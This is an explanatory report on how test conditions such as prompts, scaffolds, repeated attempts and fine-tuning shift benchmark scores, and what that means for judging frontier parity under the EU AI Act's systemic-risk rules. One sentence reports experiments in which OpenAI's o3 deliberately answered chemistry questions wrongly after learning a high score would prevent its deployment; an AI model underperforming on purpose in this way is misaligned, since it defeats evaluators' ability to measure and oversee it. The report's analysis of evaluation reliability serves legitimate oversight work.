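# Which test conditions count when judging whether an AI model matches the frontier under the EU AI Act

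## What does the EU AI Act compare with the frontier, and what is elicitation?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It appeared in the Union's Official Journal in July 2024, and an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of it from 27 July 2026. The law deals separately with AI systems and with general-purpose AI models, the large networks that products such as chatbots run on. The European Parliament's briefing on the law's timetable, *AI Act* (2025), says that the rules for systems depend on risk and those for models on capability.

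A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a user interface as an example. (The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models.) Anyone who opens a chatbot is therefore using a system with a model inside it.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models. Identifying those models requires comparing them with others, but a model's test results vary with the wording of the request, the software around the model and any further training. The Act does not specify which of these a tester should supply.

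### The legal test

The comparison rests on three definitions in Article 3 of the Act. Article 3(63), as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market are excluded. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. Providers must normally document these models because, according to the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), companies that build on a model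 need to understand what it can do. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty under certain conditions, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 3(64) counts a model's capabilities as high-impact if they equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition does not specify a score, a list of tasks or a model to compare against, and lawyers can argue about what "recorded" requires. It is also entirely relative, so a model can have high-impact capabilities at release and lack them two years later without changing, because other developers have released more capable models.

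Article 3(65) then uses that comparison to define systemic risk. Such a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists examples including lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

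The 2026 amendments did not change any of the three definitions. They changed the meaning of "safety component" in Article 3 and added two definitions concerning company size. The amending text is available in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference site on the Act.

Article 51 uses the definitions to classify models. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classified as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (usually shortened to "systemic-risk model") in one of two ways. Under point (a) of the first paragraph, it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact,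 taking into account criteria in an annex.

The second paragraph of the article provides a shortcut to point (a). If training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. That threshold is a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for counting as a general-purpose model. Nobody has to test the model to apply it, because engineers can estimate the computation from the hardware or from the model's design. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission allows a 30% margin of error either way, with the assumptions documented. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it one of several "relevant approximations".

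A provider in the class must evaluate its model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, add to those that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model.

### When somebody has to judge parity

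A very large model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities because of the amount of computation used to train it. If the company that trained it accepts the consequences, no comparison with the frontier takes place. A parity finding, meaning a conclusion that a model has high-impact capabilities because it matches or exceeds the frontier, is necessary only when the amount of computation doesn't decide the question.

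One such occasion is a provider's challenge to the presumption. The European Commission says that a provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, the evidence may include benchmark results and scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from a model's size and training).

Such challenges could become common. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an article for the regulatory news service MLex, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The threshold reflects the technology of about 2023. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the Act, explain in a statement on the Future of Life Institute site that they wrote for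 only about 5 to 15 providers, because they took parity with the most advanced models to be the core of the definition. If the threshold catches dozens of models, many will be some way behind the frontier, and their providers will have good reason to point that out.

The Commission could raise the threshold. Its fact page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, lists the threshold as under review, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) includes that review among the year's priorities. However, Bertuzzi found no commitment to an update by April. A higher threshold would not remove the difficulty, because although fewer providers above it would bring challenges, more capable models would fall below it.

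The other main occasion for a comparison is when the Commission considers designating a model below the threshold, which it can do on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it. Not every designation requires finding that the model matches the frontier, since point (b) also covers equivalent *impact*, and a model with an enormous number of users might qualify on that ground. If the ground is capability, though, the Commission has to judge how the model compares with the best. It has already indicated that the tools and software around a model may matter here. It named scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, call tools and act over many steps, as one way in which a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk, and in guidance on AI agents it called autonomy and tool use factors that can be decisive.

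A provider whose model is below the compute threshold may itself have to compare the model with the frontier. Point (a) depends on capability, and the compute-based presumption is only one way of meeting it. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets point (a) or it becomes known that it will. On that wording, a developer that reached the frontier with half the threshold computation would have to notify the Commission. This duty is easy to overlook because the Commission's FAQ calls point (a) the "compute threshold condition".

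Parity can also come up again after a designation. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, such as the release of stronger models at the frontier. Its model would then be compared with those.

No decision yet shows providers which test conditions the Commission would accept. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request access to models for evaluation, fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have models withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes notifications from providers and technical dialogues with them, but no designation. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. It appears not to have done so, and its pages record no designation on capability grounds.

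### One model, four results

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolding or further training.

A small hotel's booking program crashes every few days, and nobody knows why. A tester pastes the code and the complaint into a model's empty text window, gives it no other help, and takes the first answer. The model suggests a plausible fix, but for the wrong part of the program.

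The tester then writes a better prompt that explains what the program should do, includes the error log, and asks the model to list possible causes before choosing one. The model now finds the real cause, two bookings that arrive in the same second, but its fix contains a typo that stops the program from starting.

Next the tester connects the model to a terminal, where it can run commands on a computer, and adds scaffolding that feeds each command's output back to the model. The model runs the repaired program, gets an error, corrects it, and tries again until the program stops crashing.

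Finally, the tester fine-tunes the model by training it further on a few thousand solved bugs of the same kind, and the new version produces a working repair on its first attempt.

The methods up to and including terminal access leave the model's weights unchanged. The weights are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Fine-tuning changes them, which is why people dispute whether it reveals an ability or creates one.

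Suppose the tester repeats the exercise on 100 bugs, since one bug proves little. The model repairs 20 with the bare request, 35 with the better prompt, 60 with the terminal and 70 after fine-tuning. If the reference model, whose score others must reach, has a recorded score of 55, the model falls well short of the frontier with a prompt alone but passes with a terminal.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and the score it would reach with better elicitation. For the tester who stops at the better prompt, the gap is at least 35 points. It may be larger, since nobody knows whether 70 is the highest score the model can reach or only the best result so far. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a score below what the model can do, whether because of haste, lack of skill or a wish for a low number. It makes failures harder to interpret than successes.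 A model that repairs a bug can repair that bug under those conditions, but a failure may be due to the tester rather than the model.

The reference model's score of 55 also depends on how it was tested. If its testers used a bare prompt, and it would have scored 85 with a terminal, then comparing our model's 60 with that 55 overstates how capable our model is relative to the reference model. Testing our model carefully does not make the comparison fair if the reference score came from a different set-up.

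### Three candidate standards

A regulator could choose among three broad answers to the question of which conditions count.

Default deployed behaviour is what an ordinary user gets from the released product, with its standard settings and safeguards. The test gives the model a terminal only if the product includes one, and it counts refusals as part of the result. Results under this standard are close to what the public gets on the day of the test, but they depend on settings that the provider can change the following week and that may differ between products using the same model.

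Standardised elicitation means applying one published procedure to every model, with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts. This resolves the complaint about the 55 above, because both sides of the comparison are tested under the same conditions. Those conditions may still suit one developer's model better than another's, which would make the comparison unfair.

Maximal elicitation is the best result that skilled testers can obtain within a stated budget, with fine-tuning if it helps. It comes closest to what a determined user or a well-funded attacker might achieve. However, the score depends on the testers as well as the model, so a better team or a larger budget could raise it.

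In the invented example, a provider's model, sold as a plain chat product, might score 35 under the deployed standard, 60 under a fixed procedure that includes a terminal, and 70 under maximal elicitation, so its classification would depend on which standard is used.

The Act names none of the three, but its phrase "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" is broad enough to cover each of them. Its mention of benchmarks does not favour a fixed procedure, because a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and two laboratories can run the same tasks with very different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts.

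Secondary rules could fill the gap. Article 51 provides for the Commission to supplement the benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of legislation that the Commission adopts itself. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had de-prioritised the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had also not yet asked the European standards bodies for a technical standard on general-purpose models by October 2026.

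So far, only research and guidance exist. The European Commission has promised to clarify further how it will classify models, drawing on work by its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. The Centre ran a pool of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 and has published six of their reports, including one on computation thresholds and one on a framework for categorising models (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The experts' work informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

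## How much can test conditions hide or inflate a model's standing?

The repair rates in the hotel example were made up, but researchers have measured the same effect on real models. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of improving a finished model and converts each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. A technique equivalent to a fivefold increase could raise a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, well under the Act's threshold, to the benchmark score of a model above the threshold.

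### What raises a single model's score

The wording of the request is the easiest test condition to change, and it can affect scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compares leading Chinese models with American ones. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For three sets of competition mathematics problems, CAISI used a template from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, then an exact answer, then a confidence rating. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the template. CAISI doesn't explain why, but plausibly the model does better when it works through a problem before answering, and the template makes the answer easier for the grading program to find.

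Leading models score so close together on these problems that the template alone could change which one ranks higher. GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of one set, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 97.1%. A drop of even 5% would have put GLM-5.2 behind.

The terminal raised the repair rate in the hotel example, but adding tools doesn't always help. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected cases where only the software around a model changed. In one, from the software company Vercel, success on a set of tasks rose from 80% to 100% after engineers cut the number of tools from 15 to 2. In another, a helper program for searching code added about 2 points on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test.

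Scaffolding controls what information the model gets at each step, what happens after an error and when the work stops, so it can move a score much further. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. On SWE-bench Verified, an older test of the same kind, Grok 4 scored 58.6% with an open-source scaffold and between 72% and 75% with one from its developer, xAI. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public site, runs models with more than one scaffold on a 50-task version of that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% there with a scaffold built for software repair and 34% with a general-purpose one, and OpenAI's o4-mini had scores that differed by almost 48 points between scaffolds.

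These figures warrant some caution. Zhang and colleagues are arguing for a position and chose cases that support it, and some of the numbers come from companies reporting on their own scaffolds. A fall from 68% to 34% may also reflect the harm done by an unsuitable scaffold more than the benefit of a good one.

Repeated attempts raise a score without any change to the model or its software. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average but completed the whole attack once. A tester who reported only the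 average would describe a model that stalls about halfway and omit that it can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself.

The number of attempts can also change the gap between two models. The strongest models completed the same attack in 6 or 7 out of 10 attempts. Suppose one model's true success rate is 10% and another's is 65%, a gap of 55 percentage points on a single attempt. With ten attempts, the weaker model succeeds at least once about 65% of the time and the stronger one almost always, so the gap shrinks to 35 points. But if the rates were 1% and 10%, ten attempts would widen the gap from 9 points to about 56. Allowing more attempts therefore doesn't consistently favour the weaker or the stronger model.

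Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model may do before it answers, and fine-tuning can raise them further. A model may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose. In experiments that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in September 2025, OpenAI's o3 deliberately answered chemistry questions wrongly after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment.

### The same models under several scaffolds

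Leaderboard entries often differ in several ways at once. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled test of five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with three scaffolds, and published predictions in advance. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The test used 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each.

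In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the same model fills three roles: a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. The strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the two planning scaffolds on these questions, which contradicts Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. If that pattern holds more widely, test conditions will remain a problem as models improve.

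The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software defect spoiled, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. The ReAct scaffold also came with a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Starace left the models' reasoning modes off to save money, which few testers would do when measuring the most a model can achieve. The study is good evidence that scaffolds affect some models more than others, but weaker evidence for any particular figure.

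A model can also get the same score under two scaffolds while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports such a case on CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce the results of published research by running the original code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% under each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The model therefore solved 38 of the 39 under at least one scaffold, and a tester who kept the better result for each task would report 97%. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, because two runs under one scaffold would differ as well.

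But the scaffolds also changed how a model worked. With Claude Code, the later Opus 4.6 took 3% of its answers from looking at a rendered figure, but it did so in 31% of runs with the benchmark's own scaffold.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest data. It analyses almost 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models (a model run at two reasoning settings counts as two). For each benchmark, it estimates the reliability of rankings from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the order would hold up completely in a new test). Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of particular model-and-scaffold pairs, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

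A leaderboard can be very good at ranking finished systems but poor at ranking the models inside them, and the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is about models.

A longer test doesn't solve this. Hardy and colleagues show that even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark cannot exceed

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / n).

V(model) is the variance between models after averaging their results over scaffolds. V(interaction) is the variance from particular models doing better or worse with particular scaffolds. The number of scaffolds in the test is n. If the two variances are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold but can reach 0.75 with three. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, infinitely many tasks would raise estimated reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks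 helps much more, raising projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

These estimates are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the models' ranking. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58.

By contrast, Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. The two findings may be compatible. When models range from weak to very strong, most of the order will stay the same under a different scaffold because the differences between models are large. But a parity finding concerns models that are close together, and Hardy and colleagues found many neighbouring models for which either order was about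 equally likely.

### A worked comparison

A model's score is a function, S(model, conditions), where "conditions" means everything the tester chooses, including the prompt, the tools, the scaffold and the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues use a similar notation, with the surrounding software as the second argument. To interpret a score of 60, a reader needs to know the conditions as well as the model.

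A hypothetical candidate model scores 60 with its default settings and 78 when skilled testers elicit its best performance. The frontier model used as the reference scores 70 by default and 80 when well elicited. Suppose that a candidate matches the frontier if it is no more than 5 points behind. The Act sets no such tolerance, but some allowance is hard to avoid. On a test of 100 tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference of 1 or 2 points means little.

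| Conditions | Candidate | Frontier model | Result | Parity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both default | 60 | 70 | Candidate 10 behind | No |
| Both well elicited | 78 | 80 | Candidate 2 behind | Yes |
| Candidate default, frontier well elicited | 60 | 80 | Candidate 20 behind | No |
| Candidate well elicited, frontier default | 78 | 70 | Candidate 8 ahead | Yes |

The two like-for-like comparisons lead to opposite conclusions. Better elicitation adds 18 points to the candidate's score and 10 to the frontier model's, so the gap falls from 10 points to 2. The change in the gap depends only on the difference between the two gains. If better elicitation had added 18 points to both models, they would have scored 78 and 88, and the candidate would still be 10 points behind.

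In the mixed comparisons, one model's full gain enters the result because the other model has no gain to offset it. Such comparisons can arise without bad faith. A provider that challenges its classification might compare its own model's ordinary score with the score in a rival's launch announcement, which the rival obtained with its best scaffold. The gap would then appear to be 20, when under equal conditions it is 10 or 2. The hotel example showed the opposite error, in which a carefully tested candidate was compared with an old score from a bare prompt. Here, that error makes the candidate appear to lead a model that is ahead of it under either set of equal conditions.

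The candidate may have gained more because its developer put less work into the released product, leaving more improvements for outside testers to find. The benchmark may also be running out of hard questions, leaving the frontier model little room to improve, in which case the smaller gap is partly a result of the test. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include benchmarks with and without this limit. On one set of mathematics problems, all five models compared scored between 97% and 100%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. A tester who used only the mathematics problems would find the models at parity under almost any scaffold.

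### Why equal conditions can still be unfair

The table uses "well elicited" as if it meant the same thing for both models. Running both models under one good scaffold is the simplest way to make that true, but a scaffold can suit one model better than another.

*AgencyBench* (2026) includes a small comparison of three scaffolds (the benchmark's own, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) on ten scenarios. Proprietary models did best with their own maker's scaffold, although the advantage for GPT-5.2 was only 1.3%. Two Chinese models with open weights, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, improved by 10.6% and 8.6% with Anthropic's scaffold, and the paper suggests their developers may have trained them to work with it. A regulator who chose Anthropic's scaffold as a neutral test would have unintentionally favored both models.

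The likely cause is training. A model trained with one set of commands for editing files will make more mistakes with another set, even if both do the same job. Models also have different weaknesses. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a scaffold that makes a model check its own work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. In Starace's experiment, no single scaffold was best for every model. The planner, actor and rater arrangement beat ReAct on the harder questions for the Anthropic models but not for those from Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with the scaffold that writes the whole plan first.

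*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for three models on 15 simulated customer-service tasks under four scaffolds. The testers changed only the scaffold, using one setting in the command that starts the test. Claude Sonnet completed one more task than the smaller Claude Haiku under three of the scaffolds, and three more under the fourth, which shows the model worked examples first. GPT-4o tied with Haiku under one scaffold, tied with Sonnet under another, and came last under a third. With so few tasks, chance alone could move a score by about two tasks, so the paper presents these figures as estimates and not as a formal test.

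The problem is worse when models' scores are close. Zhang and colleagues report that the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro scored within 4.9 points of each other under a common scaffold. With a tolerance of 5 points, all six would be at parity. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to Claude Code shifted its score by 9.5 points, almost twice the gap between first and sixth place. Adding the code-search helper reversed the order of two others, MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

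Testers could equalise effort instead of scaffolds, by giving each model its own scaffold and spending the same amount of time improving each one. In practice, they often spend more time on some models than others. Starace notes that METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. But comparing two models by their lower bounds can overstate or understate the gap between them if one bound is much further below the model's true performance than the other.

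Zhang and colleagues would accept either one disclosed scaffold for all models or a grid that runs every model under several scaffolds and counts how often their ranking reverses. The grid requires more test runs, but it would show whether a finding that a model matches the frontier depends on which scaffold was used.

### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI has published several comparisons much like the one a parity finding would need. In September 2025, it reported on how three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones performed on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. In results CAISI published three months later, the gap varied widely between tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best DeepSeek model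 scored 89.0% and the best American one 90.2%. On the hacking test Cybench, the scores were 40.0% and 73.5%.

In presenting the September results, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, announced that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI ran the evaluation on an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan. The people who chose the test conditions therefore worked for a government with a declared interest in the result. That doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to want the conditions in writing.

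By May 2026, CAISI had put its test conditions in writing. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the American frontier. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. All models got the same ReAct scaffold and the same token budgets (limits on the amount of text a model may read and write). CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

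CAISI calculated that the lag would be only about 2 months on DeepSeek's own figures. But DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at 3 to 6 months, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

CAISI attributes the difference between 2 months and 8 mainly to the choice of benchmarks, so at most part of it is an elicitation gap, meaning one caused by how CAISI prompted or equipped the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept up on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported but fell behind on others. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. PortBench may well be the fairer measure, because a company can't prepare for a test it has never seen.

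CAISI says that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of its prompt, scaffolding and token budget. If these conditions lower every model's score by a similar amount, they don't affect CAISI's own ranking. But they can distort a comparison between CAISI's score for one model and a developer's score for another, as in the third and fourth rows of the table above.

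The GLM-5.2 assessment of July 2026 shows how difficult it is to say whether two models were tested under equal conditions. CAISI again used the ReAct scaffold for every model. To measure "maximal capabilities", however, it ran the capability tests on versions of the American models that the public cannot get, with the developers' external filters switched off. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, had no such filters to remove. The results fit neither the default nor the maximal standard exactly, because CAISI switched off filters that are part of the default products but used a generic scaffold that it had not tuned to any particular model.

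CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

UK AISI reached a similar result for hacking and was more open about the likely direction of its error. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of the leading open-weight models at 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The institute says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it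 didn't look for the prompts or software that suited them best. It doesn't estimate how much the lag might shrink if it did.

The Kimi K3 assessment later that month did not name the leading American models it used for comparison. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, a South China Morning Post article, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for those models. No plausible change of scaffold would close a gap that large. If the scores were closer, leaving the models unnamed would be a serious defect, because the candidate's provider could not check how the testers had obtained the score it was supposed to match.

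Kimi K3's overall rating was based on less evidence than the others. Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the two institutes could run, so they had to estimate the model's general hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. Even GLM-5.2, a familiar model, scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment but 24% in the joint one, with no reason given for the change. A change of that size matters little beside a gap of 44 points, but it is as large as the gap between the two well-elicited models in the worked example.

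### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In the cases so far, the testers knew which model they were testing, but in April 2025 this was in doubt for a prominent leaderboard entry. LMArena is a public site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site ranks models by these votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this score put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

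The entry was not the model that people could download. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but LMArena objected that Meta should have been clearer. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customised the model to appeal to human voters and that Meta's reading of the site's rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes how the experimental version gave longer answers in them, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

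LMArena then tested the released version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. It did better on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's page *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time.

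The fall from 2nd place to 32nd is not an elicitation gap in the ordinary sense, because the model in S(model, conditions) changed as well as the conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 is the same model in Claude Code as in any other scaffold, but Meta had submitted a customised model under almost the same name. The extra votes for the experimental version showed that people liked its answers, not that it could solve harder problems.

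Such an entry could distort a regulator's comparison in two ways. If the regulator used it as evidence about Maverick, the released model would have appeared to be near the frontier, which its other results did not support. Other developers would have had to match a model that Meta had not released if the entry were used as the reference score. LMArena responded by changing its rules for providers and listing the downloadable version under its own full name.

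## Does the wording of the Act decide whether tools and scaffolding count?

A scaffold can shift a model's score by more than the gap between leading models, so a provider and the Commission could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is at the frontier. Both sides would have support in the text of the Act. The provider would argue that the Act classifies models and that a scaffold isn't part of a model. The Commission could reply that the Act classifies models by their capabilities, and that repairing a program with a terminal is one of those capabilities.

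Legal scholars consider the wording of these provisions unsettled. Christoph Winter, general editor of the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models, says that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Veale and Quintais (2026) found many contradictions and unclear points, both within the text and between the text and the official guidelines. In such cases the Court of Justice usually considers the wording of a provision, its context and the purpose of the law.

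### The case for judging the model alone

On a narrow reading, high-impact capabilities belong to the model alone, and a tester should add nothing that might raise its score.

The best support for this is recital 97 of the EU AI Act. Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law that help courts interpret the articles but can't override them. In this one, the legislators wrote that the notion of a general-purpose model should be "set apart" from that of an AI system for legal certainty, and that a model on its own is not a system.

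Article 3(1) describes an AI system as operating with some autonomy and producing outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which fits a scaffolded model well. In guidelines on that definition, the European Commission (2025) counts the software components that enable a system to function as part of the system's "machine". A scaffold is software of this kind, so it belongs to the system, and Article 51 classifies only models. The legislators also had a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", for a system built on a general-purpose AI model, but they did not use it in the definition of high-impact capabilities.

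Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, draw the same boundary in technical terms. They reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models don't clearly define "AI model". Sun and colleagues propose that a present-day model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, meaning the exact specification of how those parameters turn an input into an output. They count everything else as part of the system around the model.

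| Element | Part of the model, according to Sun and colleagues? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| Small add-on produced by fine-tuning and attached to the weights | Yes |
| System prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product) | No |
| Database that the model can search for information | No |
| Temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks words) | No |
| Input and output filters | Only in some cases, when they contain trained parameters |
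| An agent's memory, planning software and tools | No |

This classification is clear, but Sun and colleagues designed it to show which company is responsible for what, and it doesn't cover how to measure a model. We judge violinists with their violins, even though a violin isn't part of the violinist. Similarly, a tester doesn't have to disconnect a terminal just because it is outside the model.

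Sun and colleagues also decline to define models by the tasks they perform, because that ability may arise from the interaction between a model and the other components. If a model repairs 60 bugs with one scaffold and 30 with another, part of the higher result comes from the pairing, not from the model alone. Hardy and colleagues' reliability estimates suggest that this happens often, since some models did unusually well or badly with particular scaffolds.

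The way the Act counts computation also gives the narrow reading some support, but it is weak. Recital 111 counts the computation behind any activity meant to "enhance the capabilities of the model" before its release, and gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the creation of synthetic data as examples. These all contribute to the model's weights, which suggests that the legislators thought of capabilities as something that training produces. However, the sentence explains how to add up training computation, so it would probably list only training activities under either reading.

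The narrow reading also makes the law more predictable. A developer can test its own model before release, but not with every scaffold that other companies will write later. If those scaffolds counted, the developer might have to notify the Commission because of software it had never seen.

### The case for counting what a model does with tools

In ordinary usage, a capability is something a person or thing can do, and the word rarely implies doing it without equipment. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) fits this usage. Such a model is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into many downstream systems, so being able to be integrated is part of what makes a model general-purpose.

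The broad reading also fits the fact that a model cannot perform any task without a system around it. Somebody has to run its weights on a computer, feed in text and collect the output. Sun and colleagues accept this, since under their definitions only systems receive input from an environment and act on it. If performance inside a system never counted as the model's own, no model could competently perform a range of tasks, so none would meet the definition in Article 3(63).

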